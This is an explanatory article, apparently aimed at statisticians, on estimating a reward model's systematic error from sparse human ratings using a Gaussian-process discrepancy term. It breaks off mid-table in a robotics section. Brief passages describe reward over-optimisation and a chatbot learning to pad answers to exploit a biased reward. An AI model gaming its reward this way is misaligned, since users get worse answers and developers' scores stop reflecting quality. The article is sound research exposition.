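# Modelling systematic error in reward models from sparse human ratings

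## What is a reward model, and how can it be wrong?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. Chatbot developers use one because a training run produces far more answers than people could read. They ask people to judge a small sample, fit the reward model to those judgements, and use it to score everything else. These scores guide the chatbot's training, so a consistent error in the reward model tends to reappear in the chatbot's behaviour. One statistical remedy is to add a second function, the discrepancy term, which estimates the reward model's systematic error from a limited number of ratings.

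Let x stand for a prompt together with one output. The reward model gives x the score f(x,θ), where θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. The target reward r*(x) is the judgement that the developers want the model to predict, such as the verdict an expert would reach after careful reading.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The training method built around a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. They then have the model produce several answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer is better, and fit the reward model to those choices. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy,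 so that its answers earn higher scores. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. This penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one.

In mathematics and coding, developers can often use a program instead of human raters to check answers. Liu and colleagues say that human feedback remains necessary for subjective tasks, where nobody can write such a program.

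The method took its modern form in work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which showed the better behaviour. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair. After 700 choices, the robots performed nearly as well as when they were trained on the true reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which took less than an hour of human work. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

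### Comparisons and ratings

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty of scoring to the lack of a reference point, because someone who judges each item in isolation has to remember their own scale and apply it to the next one.

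To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two outputs to the same prompt, x₁ and x₂, it reads

P(a rater prefers x₁ to x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[f(x₁,θ) − f(x₂,θ)])).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the θ that makes the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and comparisons alone cannot determine the scores' absolute level.

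The formula allows for rater error by giving the worse output some chance of being preferred, a chance that shrinks as the gap between the outputs widens. Meta's figures for its chat model in *Llama 2* (2023) are consistent with this. Its safety reward model agreed with the annotator on 94.3% of the safety pairs where the annotator had called one answer significantly better, and on 55.3% of those where the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure. Christiano and colleagues added a fixed 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because they thought people make mistakes even on easy pairs, where the formula predicts almost no errors.

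Ratings on a scale, say from 1 to 10, need a different model. A simple one adds four parts:

y = r*(x) + b(x) + u_j + ε.

Here y is the score that rater j gives to output x. Shared rater error, b(x), is the error that all raters make on x. Rater severity, u_j, is how much harsher or more lenient rater j is than the others. Rating noise, ε, is the random variation from one rating to the next.

The two models are closely related. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model starts from a hidden utility equal to the reward plus independent noise. A comparison takes the difference between two such utilities. Severity cancels because the same person judged both outputs. Error that raters share cancels only if it is the same for both outputs, and the usual Bradley-Terry fit has no separate term for it.

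### Three kinds of error

A teacher who marks the same essay on Monday and again on Friday will often give it two different marks. Averaging reduces this rating noise, and the typical error of a mean of n independent ratings is proportional to 1/√n. Training a reward model has a similar effect, even when each example has only one label, because training fits one pattern to thousands of examples. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chat characters, by having three annotators judge each pair of responses. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair agreed with unanimous verdicts 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous pairs and 66.8% for an untrained baseline.

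Noise distorted the measurement more. Measured against single random labels, the same training appeared to raise accuracy by only about one point, from 59.0% to 60.2%. The annotators judged how engaging a response was, which is a matter of taste, and Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Checking that three people agree also cannot reveal a mistake that all three make.

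The second source of error is the reward model itself. An estate agent who prices every house by floor area will undervalue a cottage with a sea view however many sales he studies, because his formula ignores the view. Statisticians call this misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. An agent with a subtler formula who has only ever sold city flats will also misprice a farmhouse, but some farm sales would correct this. A reward model can likewise be too rigid or trained on too narrow a range of examples, and the two problems can look alike to someone who sees only its outputs.

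Meta's AI characters often answered Hindi-speaking users in English, and Nie and colleagues found that the reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. The reward model seems to have had too little Hindi training data, so another hundred thousand English comparisons would presumably have done little to help. The researchers collected extra preference pairs for Hindi prompts and added training examples drawn from the failures, and the rate of language mismatches fell from 75% to 1.5%. Because they changed the chat model's training data at the same time, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward model.

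Raters also make some errors in common. Tasters who see an expensive label on an ordinary wine may all score it too high, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Similarly, people rating a chatbot may all score an answer too high because its confident tone hides a factual slip that none of them has time to check.

Averaging scores from more raters reduces noise, but not an error that all the raters share. Suppose an answer deserves a 6, all raters overrate it by one point, and noise and differences in severity together give individual scores a standard deviation of 2. The average from four raters will be about 7, give or take 1, and the average from four hundred will be about 7, give or take 0.1. The effect of severity shrinks here only because each score comes from a different person. Averaging a hundred ratings from one harsh rater would not reduce it.

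*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper, formalizes a similar problem by comparing two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only on a set of hard inputs, where the feedback is systematically wrong. If the feedback looks nearly the same in both worlds, a developer with a limited number of queries cannot reliably tell which world they are in, and any policy they choose will fall short in at least one of them. The size of the shortfall depends on how common the hard inputs are, how strong the bias is, and how much the two rewards differ.

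What counts as a shared error depends on the choice of target. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which the game's own score does not do. Relative to the score, their ratings were all biased in the same direction. The agent trained on those ratings still beat a conventional one trained directly on the score, because random driving so rarely passes a car that the score gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues raise the same question for chatbots, where raters differ in values as well as in care. A developer has to decide whether r*(x) is an average opinion, the opinion of some group, or something else before anyone can say which ratings are mistaken.

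### Sparse coverage

Meta gathered 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. A vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments allows roughly 10⁴⁵⁰ answers of 100 fragments each. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any set of ratings. Coverage, the share of possible outputs that are close to a rated one, is therefore low. The usual reward model returns a single number for every input, which doesn't show how low coverage is. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that this neglects the uncertainty that comes from learning on a finite sample of so large a domain.

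The ratings also go out of date, because people judge outputs from an earlier version of the system and training then moves the policy towards outputs that version rarely or never produced. Christiano and colleagues saw this effect when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. On the game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Meta gathered comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, using the latest versions of the model, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

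Nie and colleagues measured the decline in a reward model trained on data up to September 2024. It ranked 72.5% of pairs from the September batch correctly, but only 56% to 58% of pairs from the October, November and December batches, where guessing would give 50%. On annotators' live conversations with the characters, its accuracy started at 60.8% and dropped to about 50%. The prompts may have changed between batches along with the chat model, so the shift in the policy may not explain the whole fall. Adding the new comparisons to the training data restored the accuracy each time, which suggests that thin coverage is a more likely cause than a model too rigid to learn the pattern.

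Stale ratings cause more error when the reward model is too rigid to represent the human reward exactly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that this is generally the case. Given unlimited comparisons of old outputs, the model then learns the best approximation it can for those outputs. A different approximation would be better for the new outputs, and more comparisons of old ones would not close the gap.

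Their remedy reuses the old labels, giving more weight to comparisons between outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. On a summarisation task, this raised the share of summaries that beat a reference from 62.9% to 73.6%. The result is weaker evidence about human ratings because a large reward model judged the summaries in place of people, and because in a separate run about two thirds of the gain appeared when the researchers only moved the reference point of the Kullback–Leibler penalty and left the reward model unchanged. When training continues into regions where the reward model is wrong, the score keeps rising while the quality stalls or falls, which is called reward over-optimisation.

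### A Gaussian process in words

Estimating a reward model's error on inputs nobody has rated requires an assumption about how errors at different inputs are related. A Gaussian process is one way to state such an assumption. The problem is similar to drawing a country's noon temperature map from a dozen weather stations. A station's reading is a good guide to the temperature a kilometre away, but hardly any guide to the temperature three hundred kilometres away. For places that far from every station, a forecaster would use the normal temperature for the season and give a wide margin of error.

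A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole maps. Before any readings, it spreads its probability over many maps, most of them smooth. Each reading makes the maps that disagree with it improbable. The maps that remain plausible nearly match around the stations and differ more between them, and the amount they differ at any spot is the uncertainty there. Formally, the values at any finite set of places follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve in several dimensions.

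The kernel is a function that takes two locations and returns the covariance of their temperatures. The length-scale sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Under the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. A long length-scale suits a plain, where one reading is informative about a whole region. Temperature varies over shorter distances in mountains, so they require a short length-scale and many more stations.

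For a reward model, each place on the map is a prompt with its output, and the temperature is the reward model's error there. One way to measure the distance between two texts is to use a language model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Liu and colleagues list). Two texts are neighbours if their lists are similar. This map has thousands of dimensions, compared with two for a map of a country, so a new output can easily be far from every rated one.

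Smoothness is also less certain for texts than for weather. Two answers that differ by a single "not" may be close neighbours yet deserve opposite scores. Nie and colleagues, who don't use a Gaussian process, also assume a reasonably smooth landscape and describe their reward models as interpolating its contours.

The readings can also be wrong. If every thermometer in the country stands in direct sun, the temperature map comes out too warm, and adding more stations like these narrows the uncertainty around the wrong temperatures. Similarly, if raters share an error, a Gaussian process fitted to their ratings predicts the wrong rewards, and more ratings with the same error reduce its uncertainty without correcting its predictions.

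## What does a discrepancy term represent?

The discrepancy term comes from the statistics of computer simulation. Scientists simulate systems that are too expensive or dangerous to experiment on freely. Their model gives an answer for every input, but they know it is imperfect, and they have only a few real measurements. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published a method for fitting such a model while estimating its systematic error. They illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk, in Russia.

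The method has since spread widely. Schenk and Romero (2026), in *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models*, list applications in many sciences, as well as several software packages in R and Python. The evidence below comes from physical systems, and applying it to reward models assumes that the two problems have the same form.

### Kennedy and O'Hagan's model

Kennedy and O'Hagan describe an observation z as

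z = ρη(x,θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Gramacy uses a falling ball as an example in his textbook, in *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity*. Derek Bingham and Jason Loeppky dropped wiffle balls, light plastic balls with holes in them, from 21 heights and timed three falls from each.

Here x is the height and z is the measured time. The simulator η(x,θ) computes a fall time from the height and θ, the quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the drag on the ball. The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between the real fall time and the simulated one when θ has its best value. It might come from the ball's spin or from air currents, if the simulator ignores them. The noise ε is the timing error on a single drop.

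The multiplier ρ rescales the simulator's output, which would help if all its times were 5% too short. In *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, Chkrebtii (2018) describes ρ as an unknown constant and δ as a function that does not depend on the simulator. Many later versions, including Gramacy's, leave ρ out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

A positive δ means that the simulator's answer is too low, so δ is the correction to add and the simulator's bias is −δ. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave δ a Gaussian process prior, which describes what the statistician knows about δ. In *Bayesian averaging of computer models with domain discrepancies*, which applies the model to the masses of atomic nuclei, Kejzlar, Neufcourt and colleagues (2019) point out that δ itself is a fixed function, not a random one.

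Kennedy and O'Hagan used another Gaussian process to approximate the simulator itself, because some simulators are very slow. Kejzlar and colleagues mention nuclear models that need hundreds to thousands of processor-core hours per run. A reward model usually scores an answer in well under a second, so it doesn't need to be approximated.

### Why leaving the term out causes overconfidence

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, uses an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work to explain the problem. The simulator is the straight line βx, where β is the machine's efficiency and has a true value of 0.65. Friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 6, the machine delivers 3.0 units of work, while the simulator with the correct β predicts 3.9.

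O'Hagan fitted the line to noisy observations without a discrepancy term. With 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, he estimated β at 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, the estimate was 0.571 and the standard deviation 0.012, so the true value was more than six standard deviations away. Unlimited data would give 0.565 with no uncertainty. If the observations instead lay between efforts of 2 and 6, where friction matters more, unlimited data would give 0.529.

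The fit goes wrong because it treats every gap between the line and an observation as independent noise, so the calculated uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. Friction has a similar effect at neighbouring efforts, so its effect doesn't average out as noise would. The ninety-one observations therefore contain much less information about β than ninety-one independent observations would.

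Leaving out the discrepancy term also makes predictions worse. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. He fitted an imperfect simulator without a discrepancy term to 91 readings from the early part of the warming. The fitted simulator predicted a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, but the real peak was 12.2. A reward model's predictions could be similarly wrong when training moves the policy beyond the outputs that people have rated.

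Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) used a Gaussian process to model δ for the simple machine. The range of plausible values for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated. The range still missed the true value of 0.65, because many combinations of β and δ fit the same observations. However, predictions within the range of the data were correct, and a developer correcting a reward model cares mainly about predictions.

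### From simulators to reward models

The parts of the model carry over as follows.

| Part of the model | Falling ball | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Input, x | Height of the drop | A prompt with one output |
| Model's answer | Simulated fall time, η(x,θ) | Score, f(x,θ) |
| Parameters, θ | Drag and gravity | The numbers that training adjusts |
| Reality | True fall time | Target reward, r*(x) |
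| Observation | Measured time, z | One person's rating, y |
| Discrepancy, δ(x) | True time minus simulated time | Target reward minus score |
| Noise, ε | Timing error on one drop | Random part of one rating |

The multiplier ρ converts the reward model's scores to the scale of the ratings. A reward model trained on comparisons gives scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, while ratings might run from 1 to 10. If two points on the reward model's scale correspond to one rating point, ρ is 0.5. The conversion also needs an added constant, because comparisons don't determine the level of the scores. From here on, f(x,θ) means the converted score, so ρ no longer appears.

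The target reward is then r*(x) = f(x,θ) + δ(x). Putting this into the equation for a rating gives

y = f(x,θ) + δ(x) + b(x) + u_j + ε.

Suppose the reward model scores an answer 7.5 when it deserves 6, so δ(x) is −1.5. The answer's confident tone leads all raters to overrate it by one point, so b(x) is 1. Rater j is half a point harsher than average, so u_j is −0.5, and noise adds 0.3. The rating is then 7.5 − 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 6.8, and the developer sees only this rating and the model's score of 7.5.

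The parameters are less alike than they appear in the table. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters from tuning parameters. A physical parameter, such as the strength of gravity, has a true value that a physicist may want to know. People adjust tuning parameters only to make a model fit better. A reward model's parameters are all tuning parameters, and their values don't matter as long as the scores are right.

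It is unclear what δ represents when θ contains billions of parameters, because Kennedy and O'Hagan define δ at the best value of θ and nobody can say what that value is. According to the *Discussion* in the manual for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, the discrepancy has no "true" value and is better understood as a simple way to represent a complicated difference.

A developer with a finished reward model can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping θ at its trained value. The score is then a known function, and δ(x) is the target minus the score. This difference includes both errors that more training data would have removed and errors that no reward model of the same design could avoid.

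### Where the analogy breaks

Kennedy and O'Hagan's method assumes that measurements are correct on average. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) states this formally by writing each observation as the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. Schenk and Romero make a similar assumption for all eight kinds of calibration they describe.

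The assumption is reasonable for a good stopwatch. If someone suspects the stopwatch runs slow, they can check it against a better clock. Human ratings may contain a shared error b(x), and checking for it requires a more trusted judgement of the same outputs, such as an expert's.

Noise and severity average out over many people, so the mean rating of an output approaches r*(x) + b(x). Subtracting the reward model's score leaves δ(x) + b(x), and a Gaussian process fitted to ordinary ratings estimates this sum. The word "discrepancy" can therefore mean either the gap between the reward model and the raters, δ(x) + b(x), or the gap between the reward model and the target, δ(x).

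These gaps can have opposite signs. Suppose the target is an expert's verdict, and hurried raters treat length as a sign of thoroughness. They overrate long answers by two points and underrate short ones by two. The reward model has learned only part of this bias, perhaps because its developers also trained it on some expert judgements.

| Answer | Target reward | Reward model | Mean rating | Gap to target, δ | Gap to raters, δ + b |
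|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and padded | 5 | 6 | 7 | −1 | +1 |
| Short and complete | 8 | 7 | 6 | +1 | −1 |

The reward model correctly ranks the short answer higher, though by too small a margin. If a developer corrects the model's scores by adding the difference between the raters' scores and the model's, the padded answer gets 7 and the short one gets 6. This reverses the ranking, and a chatbot trained on the new scores would learn to pad its answers.

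A complete correction towards the raters replaces the reward model's score on x with r*(x) + b(x), which changes the size of its error from |δ(x)| to |b(x)|. The correction therefore improves the score only where the raters' shared error is smaller than the reward model's error. In the example, it doubles the error on both answers, from one point to two.

A simulator of a falling ball rests on the laws of motion, and the measurements adjust only a few numbers in it. A reward model learns most of what it captures about answer quality from human judgements, which causes a further difficulty. If the people who supplied those judgements also favoured long answers, a flexible reward model will learn the same bias, and its score will be close to r*(x) + b(x). New ratings from similar people will then agree with the score, so the fitted discrepancy will be near zero even though the gap to the target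 is −b(x). Close agreement with new ratings is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is accurate, unless the raters are accurate.

Some developers may want only to predict what typical users like. If they define the target as the average rating from some population, and their raters represent that population, b(x) is zero by definition and the two gaps are the same. Any preference for long answers is then part of the target, and a reward model that doesn't reflect it is in error.

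### Uncertainty, noise and disagreement

Uncertainty about θ is easy to confuse with discrepancy. Suppose a developer trains five reward models of the same design on different samples of ratings. The spread of their scores for one answer roughly indicates how uncertain θ is, and this spread would narrow with more data. It reveals little about δ, because the five models may share a fault that leads them all to similar wrong scores.

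In O'Hagan's machine example, unlimited observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4 reduce the uncertainty about β to zero. The fitted line is still off by 0.09 at an effort of 4, where it gives 2.26 units of work and the machine delivers 2.17.

Even the uncertainty about θ is hard to measure in a large neural network. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) surveys fast statistical substitutes for simulators but leaves out neural networks, partly because their uncertainty estimates are often less reliable than those of Gaussian processes. Keeping θ at its trained value removes this uncertainty from the equation, but the developer is still uncertain about δ, and the Gaussian process has to represent that uncertainty.

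Repeated measurements separate noise from discrepancy. Bingham and Loeppky timed three falls from each height, and the spread among the three reflects timing noise. The difference between the average time and the simulated time estimates δ at that height, and more drops make the estimate more precise. With ratings, different people's scores for the same output vary because of each rater's severity as well as noise. Asking the same person twice would isolate the noise, provided they don't remember their first answer.

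People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Some readers like jokes in an answer about tax and others find them irritating. Severity, u_j, cannot represent this because it shifts all of a person's ratings by the same amount. The equation has no term for a taste that depends on both the person and the output, so the difference ends up in ε, where it looks like carelessness.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users would rate a joking answer 9, the other half would rate it 3, and the reward model scores it 6. If the target is the average rating across all users, the discrepancy δ is zero. For the users who like jokes, δ is +3, and for the others it is −3, so no single correction suits both groups.

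The choice of raters can also create a discrepancy where none exists. If 80% of the raters like jokes, the mean rating of the same answer is 7.8, and the fitted discrepancy is +1.8. The reward model already matches the average opinion of its users, so the apparent error comes entirely from the mix of raters.

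## How is the discrepancy estimated from a handful of ratings?

With θ kept at its trained value, estimating the discrepancy is a regression problem. The developer knows the gap between rating and score on a few outputs and wants to predict it on the rest.

### From ratings to a corrected reward

The developer first turns each output, together with its prompt, into an embedding, the list of numbers that gives its place on the map. The developer then subtracts the reward model's score from each rating to get the residual, eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ,θ). The rated outputs should not come from the reward model's training data. A flexible model fits its training labels closely, including their noise, so its residuals on the training outputs are smaller than its errors elsewhere.

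Next the developer chooses a kernel. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the errors at two outputs a distance d apart have covariance τ² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where τ² is the prior variance and ℓ the length-scale. If the developer sets τ to 1, they expect, before seeing any ratings, that the reward model is within one point of the target on about two thirds of outputs. Developers rarely know τ and ℓ, so they give each a prior distribution.

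The last steps are to condition the Gaussian process on the residuals and to predict. For a new output x, the estimated correction m(x) and its variance s²(x) are

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ e

s²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here e is the list of n residuals, K is the n × n matrix of prior covariances between the rated outputs, and k(x) lists the covariances between x and each rated output. The rating noise has variance σ², which the term σ²I adds to the diagonal of K, where I is the identity matrix. The correction is a weighted sum of the residuals. Ratings of outputs near x usually get more weight, and the matrix inverse prevents ten ratings of near-identical answers from counting as evidence from ten dissimilar ones.

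The corrected reward is f(x,θ) + m(x), with standard deviation s(x). *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (2026) uses the same sum to describe a network controller that learns the error of an imperfect model instead of learning the whole system. The paper gives the reason that the error is typically smoother and smaller. That need not be true of a reward model. If its score jumps when an answer is reworded without changing the meaning, its error jumps too, because the target reward stays the same.

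The residual also contains the raters' own errors. If the raters share an error b(x), m(x) estimates δ(x) + b(x). Severity is easier to handle when each person rates several outputs. The developer gives rater j's severity, u_j, a normal distribution and adds its variance to the covariance of any two ratings by that person.

### One rating, worked through

Suppose the prior variance and length-scale are both 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The reward model scores four answers at 7.5 each, and a rater gives one of them 6.5, so the residual is −1.0. With a single rating, K + σ²I is 1.25. The correction at distance d from the rated answer is −exp(−d²/2)/1.25, and its variance is 1 − exp(−d²)/1.25.

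| Distance from the rated answer | Correction | Standard deviation | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.45 | 6.70 |
| 1 | −0.49 | 0.84 | 7.01 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 7.39 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 7.49 |

The correction at the rated answer is −0.80 rather than −1.0 because part of the residual is probably noise. The 95% range for the corrected score is about 5.8 to 7.6, which still includes the original score. The rating has almost no effect on answers three length-scales away.

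A noise variance of 0.25 is low for human ratings. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4), the same rating would give a correction of only −0.20 at the rated answer, with a standard deviation of 0.89.

If someone also rates the answer at distance 1 and that residual is also −1.0, the correction at the first answer grows to −0.87. If the second residual is +1.0 instead, the correction at the first answer shrinks to −0.61, and the second answer gets a correction of +0.61. The standard deviation at each answer is 0.43 in both cases, because the variance depends on the positions of the ratings but not on their values. Contradictory ratings make the Gaussian process less certain only if they lead the developer to change the kernel or the noise variance.

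### Setting the variance and length-scale

The length-scale has a large effect on the answer. If it were 2 in the example, the correction at distance 3 would be −0.26 instead of −0.01. The usual way to choose between such values is to ask how probable each makes the observed residuals. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that probability is

−½ log det(K + σ²I) − ½ eᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹e.

For one rating, this expression depends only on the sum τ² + σ², so a single rating cannot separate the reward model's error from noise or help to estimate the length-scale. Repeated ratings of the same output help to estimate the noise, and comparing the residuals of outputs at various distances helps to estimate the length-scale. A few dozen ratings include few pairs of outputs that are close together, so the estimates depend a good deal on the developer's priors.

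Extreme length-scales are easy to recognise because a very short one corrects only the rated outputs and a very long one shifts every score equally. Schenk and Romero advise using expert knowledge where it exists and warn that a prior must allow every plausible value, since data cannot recover one it excludes. One practical check is to hold back some ratings and see how well each setting predicts them.

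### Refitting the reward model at the same time

Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated θ and δ together. The formula for the probability of the data stays the same, but the residuals now depend on θ, so a search has to cover both θ and the kernel's settings.

Schenk and Romero fitted the free-fall formula and a discrepancy term together, using artificial data for falling objects that they had generated from a different law. As with O'Hagan's machine, the discrepancy term widened the range of plausible parameter values, but here the range included the true value. The combined model matched the data well, but its predictions got worse when they removed the discrepancy term. A developer who fits a model and a discrepancy term together therefore has to keep using them together.

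For a large reward model, a full joint fit is hardly feasible. The standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws thousands of samples from the distribution of the unknowns, and Schenk and Romero say that a hundred thousand steps are not unusual. Each step would need new values for billions of parameters and a new score for every rated output. A few dozen ratings contain far too little information to justify this. A reasonable compromise is to refit only the multiplier and constant that convert scores to the rating scale.

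However, holding θ fixed can make widespread errors harder to correct. If the reward model undervalues short answers on every subject, for example, retraining might correct this everywhere at once. A Gaussian process whose distances mostly reflect subject matter would correct it only near the rated outputs, so each subject would need its own ratings.

### Ratings on a scale

The formulas assume continuous ratings with normally distributed noise, but real ratings are whole numbers with a minimum and a maximum. Suppose the converted score of an excellent answer is 10.6 and a rater gives it 10, the highest mark available. The residual is −0.6, and with the settings above the Gaussian process would lower the reward by 0.48, even though the rater could not have given a higher mark.

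An ordinal likelihood avoids this. It assumes that the rater forms a continuous impression, the reward plus normal noise, and reports the interval into which it falls. If t_c is the boundary between a mark of c and the next mark up, then

P(y ≤ c) = Φ([t_c − f(x,θ) − δ(x)]/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With the top boundary at 9.5 and σ at 0.5, an answer worth 10.6 gets a 10 with a probability of 98.6%. The rating is just what the reward model would predict, so it hardly changes the correction. The boundaries can also be uneven, which is useful if raters are reluctant to give a 1 or a 10.

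*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) applies a closely related model to language models that grade answers. Its statistical framework, Bridge, converts the grader's probabilities for each mark into a continuous score. It then fits an ordinal logistic regression to predict human marks from this score and from features of the answer that might explain the gap between human and model marks. The regression uses a slightly different curve in place of Φ. Replacing the features with a Gaussian process would give the ordinal model above.

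### Comparisons

With comparisons, the developer never observes a residual. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, fit a Gaussian process to people's choices between pairs of robot movements. Adding a reward model to their formula gives

P(a rater prefers x₁ to x₂) = Φ([f(x₁,θ) − f(x₂,θ) + δ(x₁) − δ(x₂)]/(√2 σ)).

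A comparison of two outputs involves only the difference between their discrepancies, so any constant added to δ cancels. In RLHF, the two outputs usually answer the same prompt, in which case any error that depends only on the prompt also cancels. These cancelled errors do no harm when training only has to rank answers to one prompt, but they matter if the developer compares scores across prompts or blocks every answer that scores below a threshold.

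Bıyık and colleagues set the level by fixing the reward of an arbitrary reference point at zero. They note that direct evaluations, where available, can enter the model in the same way, so a few ratings could set the level of a discrepancy learned from comparisons.

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, less than a precise rating. Take two answers at distance 3 that the reward model scores equally, with the same prior and noise as before. If a rater prefers the first, the expected correction is about +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, and the standard deviation of each correction falls from 1.00 to 0.87. A single rating of one answer reduced the standard deviation of its correction to 0.45. No number of comparisons between the two answers reduces the uncertainty in the average of their corrections. In practice, ratings may have less of an advantage, because a rater's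 severity affects ratings but cancels out in comparisons.

### Approximation and cost

When the likelihood is not normal, the exact result of conditioning is no longer a Gaussian process, and the formulas for m and s² don't apply directly. Bıyık and colleagues describe two common approximations. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable values of the function at the observed points and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature there. Expectation propagation replaces each observation's likelihood with a normal curve and adjusts the curves one at a time until they stop changing. Expectation propagation is more accurate, but Laplace is faster, so Bıyık and colleagues chose Laplace.

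Even with normal noise, solving the equations takes roughly n³/3 multiplications, so ten times as many ratings need a thousand times as much work. A thousand ratings need about 300 million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. For 1.4 million ratings, the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2, the table K alone would fill about 16 terabytes. With normal noise, a developer can replace repeated ratings of an output with their average, which has a smaller noise variance, so the size of the computation depends only on the number of distinct outputs.

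In *Variational Calibration of Computer Models*, Marmin and Filippone (2018) avoid the large table by approximating the Gaussian process with a weighted sum of sine and cosine functions whose frequencies are drawn at random. Computing time then grows in proportion to the number of observations, but still with the cube of the number of functions. They estimate the weights by variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the exact answer. The method also works with likelihoods other than the normal, so it would suit a developer with a very large set of ordinal ratings. With only a few hundred ratings, there is little reason to add this approximation.

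### Deciding which texts are close

Distances between embeddings are a bigger problem than computing time. If the 4,096 numbers in an embedding were independent standard normal variables, the distance between two random texts would nearly always lie between 88 and 93. A length-scale of 1 would then give every pair a correlation of almost zero, and a length-scale of 90 would give nearly every pair a correlation of about 0.6. With either length-scale, the kernel could not distinguish similar texts from dissimilar ones. Real embeddings have more structure, because many of their coordinates vary together, but their raw distances can be uninformative for the same reason.

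A common remedy is to keep only the few directions in which the embeddings vary most, their principal components. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which uses a Gaussian process to correct AI classifiers, does this for a workplace-safety task. The paper describes reducing a language model's 2,048 internal values to 32 components, though its summary of settings lists 256. But the directions with the most variation do not always matter for the reward model's error. They may mainly capture an answer's topic rather than its accuracy.

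The developer can also add features that are likely to matter. For hate-speech detection, Zhang and colleagues combined word frequencies with the length of the response and the detector's own scores. Such features need sensible scaling, because a kernel with a single length-scale gives more influence to the coordinates with the widest range. For a driving task, the researchers gave ten hand-made measurements 80% of the total weight and the learned embeddings 20%. The developer could instead fit a separate length-scale for each coordinate, but a handful of ratings is too few to determine thousands of length-scales.

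### Learning a whole reward in robotics

Bıyık and colleagues modelled the entire reward with a Gaussian process, without an underlying reward model. They described each robot movement by a few features, asked a person which of two movements they preferred, and chose each new pair to be as informative as possible.

They first tested the method with simulated people and up to 200 comparisons. When the simulated reward was a curved function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than a linear reward did. When the reward was truly linear, the Gaussian process caught up with the linear model in a driving task with four features and a throwing task with two, but was still behind after 200 comparisons in a swimming task with ten. They attribute this to the number of features, and a text embedding has far more than ten dimensions.

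They then asked ten people to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately assigned the targets scores from 2 to 9, and the robot varied only the speed and angle of its shot. Everyone answered 15 comparisons for each of three methods and five more as a test.

| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
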